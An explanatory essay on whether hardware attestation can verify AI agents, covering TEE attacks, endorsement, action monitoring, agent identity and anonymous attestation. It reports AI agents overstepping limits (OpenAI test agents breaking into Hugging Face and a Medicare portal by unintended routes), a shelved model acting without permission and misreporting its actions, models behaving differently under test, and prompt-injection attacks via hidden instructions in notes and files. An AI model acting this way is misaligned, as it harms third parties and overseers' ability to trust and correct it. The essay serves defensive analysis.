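The manufacturer could instead stop vouching for any affected processor, but that would shut out the honest operators who use them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Intel can't repair its memory encryption with an update, so the weakness lasts as long as the hardware does. A bank can also block individual chips itself, but only if it knows which ones.

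### Five replies

Supporters of attestation have several ways to respond. Most of them ask the verifier to trust another organisation, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary:

| Reply | Additional party to trust | Value against a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the machine is in a known data centre | Data centre's operator | None if the owner runs the data centre |
| Have an organisation endorse the machine | Endorsing organisation | None if the owner endorses itself |
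| Require reports from several vendors | Each extra manufacturer | Small if one method defeats them all |
| Change the memory encryption | Nobody new | Limited to new chips and one class of attack |
| Inspect the machine | Inspector | Potentially high if the inspector is independent |

#### Proving where the machine is

An attestation report normally shows what a machine is running but not where it is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives an example from Google Cloud, which publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs. Anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement, and the resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre.

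Rezabek and colleagues propose a second root of trust to close this gap. The cloud provider certifies a physical or virtual TPM for each machine. The verifier obtains one report from the TPM and another from the processor's TEE. Both cover the same start-up software, so their measurements should match. If a dishonest host ran the VM in its own building and forwarded the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server, the two sets of measurements would normally disagree.

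When one customer rents a whole server, the design adds a stronger link between the physical and virtual TPMs. The physical TPM unlocks the virtual TPM's signing key only if the host has started approved software, and the confidential VM includes a hash of the matching public key in its own report. The prototype uses Intel TDX. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's system, which lacks the registers to measure software loaded after launch. Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. A bank could easily accept these delays for a large payment.

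The proof depends on Rezabek and colleagues' assumption that a cloud provider will not attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. They also assume that nobody can forge a processor's signature, but an attacker with a leaked key could. The attacker might rent a real cloud server and forge a TEE report to match its TPM. To prevent this, the verifier would also need to check that the processor named in the report belongs to the provider.

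The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps such a list. Its members record where each chip is, and a majority must approve each addition. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the first of the alliance's three planned levels is in operation. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The TPM method and continuous monitoring belong to the later levels.

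#### Endorsement by an organisation

Sakurai, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes a simpler check called TEE Anchor. Every processor with one of the main server TEEs has a unique identifier that appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that manages the machine verifies this evidence, extracts the identifier and signs a certificate containing it. The bank first carries out an ordinary attestation, then verifies the organisation's certificate and checks that its identifier matches the one in the attestation.

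This check catches the fraudster using a leaked key from a server in his basement, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to his own chip and no trusted organisation has endorsed that chip. An organisation can also revoke its endorsement as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds with Intel's TEEs and under 10 with AMD's and Arm's, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

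Similar schemes already exist. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies the provider. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement about its Intel machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticized Intel for not releasing the tools, but by September 2026 Sakurai was describing them as part of Intel's attestation software. The post also found that Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations identified the cloud provider, while Google's standard ones for TDX and SEV-SNP did not.

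TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the endorsing organisation's machines. If a developer endorses the servers in its own data centre, the regulator learns only that the developer says they are its servers. A cloud company may also have a stake in the result, as Google does when it hosts its own models. A government can also put pressure on an honest provider. The post notes that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Such letters mainly endanger secrets, not the identity of the model.

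The bank can still reasonably rely on endorsement when the agent's operator rents from an unconnected cloud company, because the operator would need an accomplice inside the data centre to tamper with the machine. If the operator uses its own servers, the bank should treat the attestation as little more than a signed promise, particularly for a £40,000 payment, which could cover the cost of the tampering equipment many times over.

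#### Reports from several vendors

A verifier could ask for evidence from more than one manufacturer. Intel (2026) already offers a service that checks a confidential VM, on Intel or other hardware, together with its NVIDIA GPUs. The combined check catches a fault in either report, but the two reports aren't independent because the GPU's protection depends on the VM.

Running the same model on an Intel machine and an AMD machine would provide more independent evidence. Suppose the regulator thinks a developer has a 10% chance of being able to forge each manufacturer's report. If these chances were independent, the chance of forging both would be 1%. But TEE.fail affected both manufacturers' systems, so the true figure could be much closer to 10%. If one developer owns both machines, its staff can also tamper with both.

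Running a job on machines with different owners would help more than running it on different types of chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that if several operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. Any comparison of their results would have to allow for rounding differences between machines. Using more operators also makes the weights harder to keep secret, because someone could steal them from any operator that holds a copy.

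#### Changing the memory encryption

Sakurai traces the recent physical attacks partly to the way current servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so repetitions reveal information. Intel's older TEE for consumer PCs varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Fixing the problem would require new hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic to wait for as of 2026.

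Some recent Intel processors can also detect changes to memory. Intel (2026) describes a mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each small block of data, so a random alteration has about one chance in 268 million of going unnoticed. The check value takes up space otherwise used to correct memory errors, which makes the machine less reliable. Intel recommends the mode against one earlier attack, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the encrypted data, and two of the processor groups that offer it are on Intel's list for TEE.fail.

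AMD has a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the TEE.fail attack succeeded even with it switched on. TEE.fail also recommends software changes, which The Hacker News says are likely to be expensive.

Of the five replies, only better encryption does not require the verifier to trust anyone new. It would not prevent attacks through other weaknesses, such as the one through which the root key of first-generation SEV-SNP chips leaked.

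#### Physical inspection

A regulator could send its own inspectors to the data centre to record each processor's identifier, seal the servers and fit sensors that report when someone opens a case. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Apple, in which the machines have intrusion detection and an outside party certifies the hardware.

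Inspection is the most promising response when the developer is under suspicion. The regulator has to trust the inspectors, but it can choose them, and it has no say in who owns the machine.

The developer could have extracted a key before the inspectors arrived. On Intel machines, the inspectors could begin with a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. They would also need sensors that work between visits, because *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

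The post also argues that checking every processor by hand doesn't scale, but whether it does depends on what the regulator wants to check. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At ten minutes each, the first inspection would take about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A government could pay for this at a handful of large developers, but nobody could do it for every small firm that runs a payment agent on its own server.

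### What would settle the question

For rented machines, the main uncertainty is how quickly verifiers stop accepting a leaked key. Manufacturers and cloud companies could measure this by announcing that a test key had leaked and recording when each verifier began rejecting it. If most verifiers took months, the bank would need to keep its own list of approved chips.

For machines held by the party being checked, a manufacturer would first have to include the owner as a potential attacker in its threat model. It would then have to let independent researchers attack the chips without restrictions. One successful attack would refute the claim that the hardware is secure against its owner, while several years of failed attempts by well-funded teams would gradually support it. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on openly designed chips that would meet this standard, including one with a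 physical unclonable function, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* predicts that the chips will take years.

Regulators could test inspection much sooner. They could pay a team to tamper with sealed servers between visits and count how many attempts the inspectors and sensors caught. Even if the inspectors and sensors caught all 30 attempts in a trial, the true rate of missed attempts could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence), so regulators would want a larger trial before relying on the seals.

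## Whether a verified configuration predicts behaviour

Suppose the chips are sound and nobody has forged the agent's attestation report. The bank still has to work out from a matching hash whether the agent will pay the right supplier the right amount. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The report is genuine: a real chip signed it in answer to the bank's challenge.
2. The parts that the report measures are identical to the approved ones.
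3. The approved parts behave acceptably in this job.

Attestation supports the first two steps. The third depends on how well somebody tested the approved version and how closely the tests resembled the work the model will do. For example, a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions may be acceptable for drafting letters but not for transferring money.

If the bank is 99% sure of the first step, 99% sure of the second and 90% sure of the third, the chance that all three hold is about 88%. Better hardware that raised the first figure to 99.9% would raise that chance only to 89%. If the bank instead had no attestation and gave the operator a 70% chance of running the approved version, the overall chance would fall to 63%. Adding attestation therefore helps a bank a lot, but improving it further helps little until the testing improves.

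*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the limits of attestation for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency publishes a signed list of approved hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. An auditor can then confirm that the agency scored an application with the version it had announced. The model may still be badly calibrated, the rubric may reward the wrong things, and the training data may have favoured certain institutions or languages. If the agency approved a biased model, the hash would still match every time. The paper also lists two other limits: undisclosed hardware flaws, and hidden instructions in an application that the agency's cleaning program fails to remove.

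### What the measurement leaves out

The loader measures the parts that exist before the agent starts work, but much of what determines a payment arrives later, including the customer's instruction, the documents the agent retrieves, and the results its tools return. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so two agents with the same configuration can behave differently if one has a year of notes. A misleading document can do lasting damage if the agent copies part of it into its notes.

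The measurement also leaves out any model that the agent calls on another company's servers. Guan notes that even a signed response from such a service doesn't rule out hidden policy software that changes how the service handles a request. The measurement doesn't cover packages that the agent installs after loading, unless some component measures them separately.

The two-digit example from earlier shows which changes the bank would notice. The agent pays suppliers' invoices. Its weights hash to 76 and the rest of its configuration to 15, and the bank expects the report data to be 93. The weights and the program that runs them stay the same throughout, and each row starts again from the approved agent:

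| Change | Configuration hash | Report data | Bank's check | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 93 | Match | The agent pays the right supplier |
| The operator deletes "pay only listed suppliers" from the system prompt | 16 | 94 | Mismatch | The agent pays anyone who sends an invoice |
| The operator replaces the tool that looks up suppliers' account numbers | 18 | 96 | Mismatch | The agent pays the account that the new tool returns |
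| An outside company alters the database that the approved tool consults | 15 | 93 | Match | The agent pays the wrong account |
| The agent reads an invoice with a fraudster's account number | 15 | 93 | Match | The agent pays the fraudster |

In each of the last three rows, the money can end up in the wrong account, but the bank gets a warning in only one.

An operator can hash documents too. In Bicakci's design, the TEE hashes the complete input to the model, including the application, and signs this hash together with the score. If an applicant appeals, the auditor can establish what input the model received. But nobody can approve an application's hash before the application arrives, so the hash helps investigate a bad decision but does little to prevent one.

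Cleaning the input helps with some attacks. Bicakci's system strips out invisible text, flags phrases such as "assign maximum score", and keeps a record of what it found. The cleaning program runs outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to rerun it on the original file to check its work. Cleaning also couldn't help with the false invoice, which contains a wrong number but no hidden instruction.

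### A valid signature on an unsafe model

A system can fail even if the operator measures all of it and nobody sends it a misleading document. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it followed human intent. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did.

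Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and that OpenAI would investigate why it had become worse at staying within scope and authorisation. The fault presumably arose in training, since OpenAI was testing its own model and not an altered copy.

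If OpenAI had released the model, it could have signed the weights. An operator's loader could have hashed them correctly, and the bank's verifier would have found a match. Even with every signature valid, the agent might still have made a payment that the customer hadn't authorised. OpenAI found the problem by testing the model, and checking the files could not have revealed it.

Attestation could still have helped after the tests, because a bank that had read the results could have put the model's hash on a list of versions it refuses. A signed record of tool calls would also be useful with a model like this one, because the software around the model writes the record without relying on the model's description of its actions.

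### When test results carry over

Supporters of attestation reasonably reply that tests of an approved version don't show how a different version will behave, so the bank can't use the third step without the second. The operator's own signed records can't replace the second step because, as Sokolov points out, they come from the party under suspicion.

Models can differ greatly in how they respond to the same attack. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) hid an instruction in notes and gave them to agents built on five different models. Without defences, the attack always succeeded on two of the models, while another resisted it 93% of the time. A bank that relied on test results for the resistant model would be badly misled if the operator had switched to one of the others.

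A match makes test results relevant, but the bank also needs to know how strong they are. Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests of the agent and it passes all of them. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate p that fits this result satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 passes, the true rate could still be 0.1%. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a month could then make ten bad ones.

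This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real invoices are of a kind that the auditor never tried. The tests provide no limit on the failure rate for these. In the worst case the agent fails on all of them, and the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

or about 210 bad payments a month. Fraudsters make the problem worse because they look for exactly the kind of invoice that the auditor missed, and send more of them once they find it.

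The bank can reasonably carry test results over to a deployed agent if four conditions hold:

- The measurement covers the whole configuration that the auditor tested, including the prompt and tools, and it matches.
- The tests included the kinds of instructions, documents and tool results that the agent will meet, including hostile ones.
- The parts that nobody measured stay the same, or the auditor varied them as much as they will vary in use, or a fixed rule outside the model limits the damage they can do.
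- The model doesn't behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

An agent that reads invoices only from the customer's own accounting system, starts each job without old notes and can't pay more than £500 comes close to meeting the first three conditions. An agent that browses the web, keeps a long memory and installs its own software doesn't come close, however carefully the operator measures its weights. The fourth condition is hard to establish for any capable model, and the hash doesn't help, because a model that passed the test and later misbehaved would still be the same file.

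### Attesting properties instead of files

Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected to hash-based attestation in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), long before anyone applied it to language models. They argued that a remote party wants to know how a program behaves, but a signed hash only identifies the program. Any conclusion about behaviour then depends on trusting the vendor.

They also pointed out that hashes work poorly for software that gets updated. If customers can install any combination of ten patches, the program has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible versions, without counting different installation orders. The verifier's list of approved versions will probably be out of date, and some customers will delay security patches so that their machines keep passing the check. An operator that patches its agents every week would also have to choose between delaying patches and risking a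 failed check.

Haldar and colleagues proposed checking properties of the program instead. Their method uses a language runtime, the software that executes programs written in a language such as Java. They call it a virtual machine, but it runs one program at a time and isn't a confidential VM. The runtime controls everything the program does, and Java code keeps enough of its original structure for another program to analyse it. A remote server can therefore send a small checking program, which the runtime runs before signing the result. Different programs can pass if they have the required property.

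In Haldar and colleagues' first prototype, the checking program monitored messages in a simple file-sharing network. Attackers can direct a flood of traffic at a victim by falsely announcing that the victim's machine has a popular file. The checker confirmed that a machine announcing itself gave its own address, and that a machine offering a file had it. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. Haldar and colleagues didn't report trials against attackers.

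The second prototype was for a project in which volunteers' computers search for very large prime numbers. The server sent each computer a test of its speed and arithmetic accuracy, and could use the signed results to decide which work to give it. If a computer failed the test, the server could give it easier work instead of disconnecting it. Similarly, a bank could set a lower payment limit for an agent that has only some of the properties the bank wants.

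Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so their chain of signatures started with the operating system. The runtime and its libraries also needed ordinary hash-based attestation, because a malicious runtime could sign false results. Their method therefore still needs a hash, but of a smaller and more stable piece of software.

The properties they checked were simple, such as whether an address was correct. Nobody can analyse a language model's weights in this way to establish that the model will stay within its instructions. The method is better suited to the ordinary software around the model. The guardrail wrapper that Jin and colleagues built works on much the same principle, although a guardrail that is itself a language model makes mistakes.

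PAL\*M uses property attestation instead. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that the verifier can't recompute the reference values for a property as it can for a file, so it has to get them from a trusted third party. If the property is a test score, the bank relies on whoever decided that the score was good enough, which brings it back to the third step.

### Checking an agent's build

Nguyen and Husain's system, ATI, keeps exact matching but applies it to more of the configuration. Before an agent acts, a program outside the model compares the model's name, one designated tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. Other parts of the system check the agent's identity and certificate, restrict its database calls and keep a signed log.

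They tested ATI in a simulated network of eight organisations, although the attacks involved only two. Each attack had five wordings, and they ran each wording three times on each of five models, for a planned total of 75 trials. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The table shows the effect of adding the configuration check:

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
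|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A document contains a hidden instruction | 52% | 52% |

The figures in the first column are above zero where a model sometimes refused to cooperate with the attack. No model could refuse the swap, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work. This strongly supports the view that a bank needs a verified configuration. The last row supports the sceptics equally strongly, since verifying the model, tool and prompt made no difference to an agent that read a hostile document.

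Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with all of ATI's checks on and 91% with none. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, far less time than a model takes to write an answer.

The 100% figures hold only if the machine reports its configuration accurately. The tests used no security chip or TEE, and the checking program ran in the same process as the agent, so whoever controlled the machine could have falsified the result. The prototype also identified the approved tool by its module and function names, so a replacement with the same names would presumably have passed. Checking a hash of the tool's code would have prevented this.

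In the experiment, each organisation checked its own agents, but the bank needs to check an agent that someone else operates. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package in which the agent sends a signed report of its model, tools and prompt to the organisation it contacts, but the results in the table don't come from that package. If the operator's confidential VM produced this report, as in the loader example, the bank would no longer have to trust the operator's own account.

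### Watching what the agent does

A hostile document can change an agent's behaviour without changing its configuration, so some researchers propose attesting the agent's actions as well. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for research supercomputers, where an agent might read a poisoned file and send a scientist's data to an attacker. The agent would be running the right software under the right user's account, so neither an identity check nor a hash would reveal the attack.

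AEGIS starts from a profile of what the agent's task requires: which files it may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools and how much time and memory it may use, and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS then ties the profile to that job so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile.

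While the agent runs, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records each time the agent opens a file, connects to the network or starts a program. Once a second, the monitor signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, they may be passing data between projects.

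Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack: a poisoned data file, a hostile file left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each kind in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, half the reporting interval, because the researchers started each attack midway between two reports. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds but raised the verifier's processor use from 0.04% to 0.44%.

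Li and colleagues also ran the four attacks in a separate simulation to learn which parts of AEGIS mattered. Without its list of known attack phrases, AEGIS missed the compromised tool but caught the other three attacks. With only the list of permitted file paths, it caught none. Three simpler defences caught two attacks each, and a fourth, which looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately, caught none. These results show that each part of AEGIS has a use, but they are a poor guide to the share of real attacks it would catch, because they come from only four attacks, which Li and colleagues designed themselves.

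AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but the sample is so small that, by the formula above, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profile, that it reacts only after an attack has begun, and that it relies on an uncompromised kernel. The delay is a serious problem for payments. In the trials, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the machine before AEGIS detected the attack. That is a tiny part of a supercomputer dataset, but 519 bytes could hold a complete payment instruction. The bank would want a rule that stops the request before it leaves, and ATI has some rules of this kind. One blocks attempts by outside organisations to change a database, and it raised the share of such attacks that failed from 16% to 71%. Some still succeeded, partly because the rule applies only when the agent uses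 one particular command.

A profile also can't catch a harmful action that it permits. When the agent pays the false invoice, the profile permits the file it opens, the bank it contacts and the amount it pays. A profile could list the approved account numbers, but somebody would have to keep that list correct, and the agent would have less freedom to deal with new suppliers.

*KNOX* (2026) would have a TEE sign a statement about every step of an agent's work, including each model call, each decision about whether to allow an action and each task the agent hands on. The TEE first derives a policy from the user's instruction, the applicable regulations and a condition for stopping. It signs the policy together with hashes of these inputs, so nobody can replace it with a more permissive policy later. The bank could then check that the agent had followed a policy based on what the customer asked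 for. But the bank would again need tests to judge how well the program turns instructions into policies.

### Comparing predictions with results

Neither ATI's nor AEGIS's tests compared a prediction made before deployment with what happened afterwards. Auditors could make this comparison possible by testing a few dozen agents and publishing an expected failure rate for each. The operators would then run the agents with attested configurations, and investigators would count the failures in real use. If the auditors predicted a rate of 0.1%, about three of the first 3,000 requests should fail. Thirty failures would mean the true rate was closer to 1%.

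Some operators would need to change their agents' prompts or models after the tests, as many already do. If the predictions were accurate only for the unchanged agents, a verified configuration would deserve much of the trust its supporters place in it. If the predictions were equally poor for both groups, unmeasured documents and instructions would probably matter more than the configuration, or the tests would be too weak for their results to be worth relying on later.

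A cheaper laboratory experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could vary the documents, notes and tool results while keeping one configuration fixed, then vary the model and prompt while keeping those inputs fixed. Including trivial edits, such as a corrected spelling mistake, would show how often a mismatch accompanies a real change in behaviour. If trivial edits almost never change behaviour, the bank could accept agents with small, documented changes while it waits for a new audit, and operators would have less reason to delay security patches.

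## Whether agents should have to carry a persistent identity

An agent can harm an organisation that never agreed to deal with it and so never had a chance to check its configuration. The main argument for making every agent carry a persistent identifier is that the organisation could then trace the agent. Two incidents in 2026 show how tracing works without such an identifier. Both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing internally.

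### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents but says the company didn't know which model powered them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

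According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after it was broken into, and told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's hostnames. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned that it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to replace credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

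In the other incident, on 18 June in California and early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Services Australia didn't notice. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, while reviewing old training and test runs because of the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the message the following afternoon.

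| Stage | Time taken | Could an identifier have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: start of intrusion to public disclosure | 5 days | Probably not, since Hugging Face found the attack by its behaviour |
| Hugging Face: disclosure to attribution | 4 days | Yes, if the agents had presented it |
| Medicare: access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Only if the agency had noticed it in its logs |
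| Medicare: internal record to email | At least 29 days | No |
| Medicare: email to first reading | 35.5 hours | No |

The four days mattered at Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI didn't begin shutting down the evaluation until 20 July. If Hugging Face had known whom to call when it detected the intrusion, OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier.

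The benefit in the Medicare case is much less certain. An identifier in a log helps only if somebody reads the log, and a public statistics portal might receive thousands of legitimate requests from agents. Even perfect tracing by the agency would not have addressed the 29 days that OpenAI took to report what it knew. That delay needed a different remedy, such as a reporting deadline. The EU's data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, and a similar deadline for AI incidents would have cut the delay by about 26 days.

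Knowing the operator also doesn't establish what the agent did. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The agency would have needed its own logs, or a signed record of the agent's actions, to check either account.

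In both incidents, knowing only the operator's name would have given the victim most of the benefit. Hugging Face described the attacker as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and a lasting reputation is of little use for an agent that exists for a few hours. These cases support requiring operators to identify themselves more than giving each agent a permanent name.

### What an identifier would not have prevented

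OpenAI could have stopped its agents sooner without outside help. On 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, its staff traced suspicious activity in the research environment to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. An identifier would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew the agents were its own.

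An agent acting outside its instructions may also stop using its identifier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet. If Hugging Face had relied on the names attached to those credentials, it would have blamed the wrong people.

The operator could have a network gateway attach the identifier to everything that leaves its systems, so that the agent couldn't choose to omit it. But a gateway can't label traffic that goes around it, and the July agents had reached the internet by a route that OpenAI hadn't intended to give them.

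A requirement would therefore depend on the receiving service refusing requests without an identifier. This is reasonable for a bank, which already makes customers log in. The Medicare portal, however, publishes statistics for anyone. Its software can't reliably distinguish an unlabelled agent from a person with a browser based on a single request, so to keep unlabelled agents out it would have to ask every visitor for proof, including people.

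If each Hugging Face credential had worked only with a hardware key held in its owner's device, an agent that found the credential online couldn't have used it elsewhere. That protection doesn't require a public register, or even a name that more than one service can recognise.

### The case against a requirement

Priya's booking agent might contact a hotel on Monday, a fertility clinic on Tuesday and a divorce lawyer on Wednesday. If it presents the same identifier to all three, anyone who obtains their records can link the three contacts. The hotel has her passport details, so the linked records would also identify her. Four Australian public bodies could have used a shared identifier to discover that OpenAI's agents had visited all of them. Investigators and data brokers would use the same identifier, so only rules about who can access the records could allow one use and prevent the other.

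The second objection is that an identity requirement could exclude people who run open-weight models themselves. Requiring only a key stored in a device would exclude few of them, since a USB security key costs about $20, but requiring an approved configuration would exclude many more. Otsuka and colleagues describe one proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters into its identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model every weekend would have to get a new identity approved each time.

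Hugging Face's experience shows why access to such models matters. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. An identity rule for dealings with outsiders would not necessarily have stopped this internal work. But a defender whose agent also had to contact other companies' systems could have been shut out if those companies accepted only models from approved providers.

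The third worry is that whoever certifies the chips, runs the approved clouds or keeps the register can decide which agents take part in commerce. A manufacturer could revoke a certificate by mistake or under political pressure. Nobody can delete an identity in Drake's registry, which protects an agent from being erased but also prevents its owner from ever starting again. A worldwide register would need governments to agree on who runs it. Kurtz and Krawiecka consider the AI rules emerging in the EU, the United States and China fundamentally incompatible, which makes such an agreement seem unlikely soon.

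### The trusted-computing dispute

Computer makers and their critics had much the same argument about PCs in 1999, when Intel gave its Pentium III processors a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites might use the number to track people across sites, and Intel left the number out of its next generation of processors.

The same year, Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the alliance that designed the first TPMs. In 2002 Microsoft revealed a plan called Palladium, under which a PC would run protected programs and attest them to outsiders. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in a widely read FAQ that such systems would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. A word processor, for instance, could encrypt documents so that no competitor's program could open them. David Safford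 of IBM replied that critics had confused the TPM with Palladium. He wrote that the chip protected the owner's keys and that the owner could switch it off.

The right to switch a chip off does little good if every bank and film service requires attestation. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepted in 2003 that most of the hardware was useful and objected mainly to attestation. He proposed an *owner override*, which would let a person sitting at the computer make it attest to software it wasn't running. The owner could still detect a virus, because a virus couldn't use the override, but no outside company could use attestation against the owner.

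An override for AI agents would let Priya use her own modified model with a hotel that accepts only popular commercial ones. It would also let the travel firm report the approved model to the bank while running a cheaper one. The hardware can't allow only the first use, because in both cases the owner of a machine is deceiving someone who relies on its report. A law could treat them differently, since a firm that sells a service to thousands of customers has a much weaker claim to conceal what it runs than a person using her own laptop.

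Events have partly supported both sides. Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, and the TPM became common for local jobs such as unlocking encrypted disks. Ordinary websites still don't require an attestation from a PC. But some banking apps won't run on a phone if the owner has installed a different operating system, even a well-maintained one. In 2023 Google engineers proposed a way for websites to request similar proof from browsers, but Google dropped it after widespread objections.

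So attestation can become compulsory without a law. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a set of slides from a confidential-computing conference, lists agent-identity schemes from Visa, Mastercard and Google. None specifies a hardware root of trust, and the slides urge the industry to supply one and standards bodies to require it. If the large payment networks required one, a shopping agent without approved hardware would have few places to shop.

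### Anonymous attestation

The first TPM design tried to prevent tracking by letting the chip create a new attestation key for each service. A *privacy certification authority* would check the chip's permanent endorsement key and certify the new one. Two services, such as a hotel and an airline, would then see unrelated keys. But the authority would know which chip held each key, and a hacker, a court or a dishonest employee could obtain its records.

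Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen, who worked for Intel, IBM and HP, published a replacement in 2004 called *direct anonymous attestation* (DAA). It lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is:

1. *Joining.* The chip creates a secret number, f. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, uses the endorsement key to confirm that the chip is genuine, then signs f without seeing it.
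2. *Signing.* When the chip signs a message, it adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the issuer's signature on its secret. The proof reveals neither the secret nor that signature, so even the issuer can't tell which chip produced it.
3. *Recognition.* The chip also sends a pseudonym and proves that it used the same f to compute it:

pseudonym = B<sup>f</sup> mod p

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The chip can derive B by hashing the service's name. Suppose p is 97, Priya's chip has f = 5, the hotel's name gives B = 3 and the airline's gives B = 10. The hotel always sees 3<sup>5</sup> mod 97, which is 49, and the airline always sees 90. Another customer's chip, with f = 7, would give the hotel 53. Anyone could find f by trial with numbers this small, but at real sizes nobody knows a practical way to find it or to establish that two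 such values came from the same chip.

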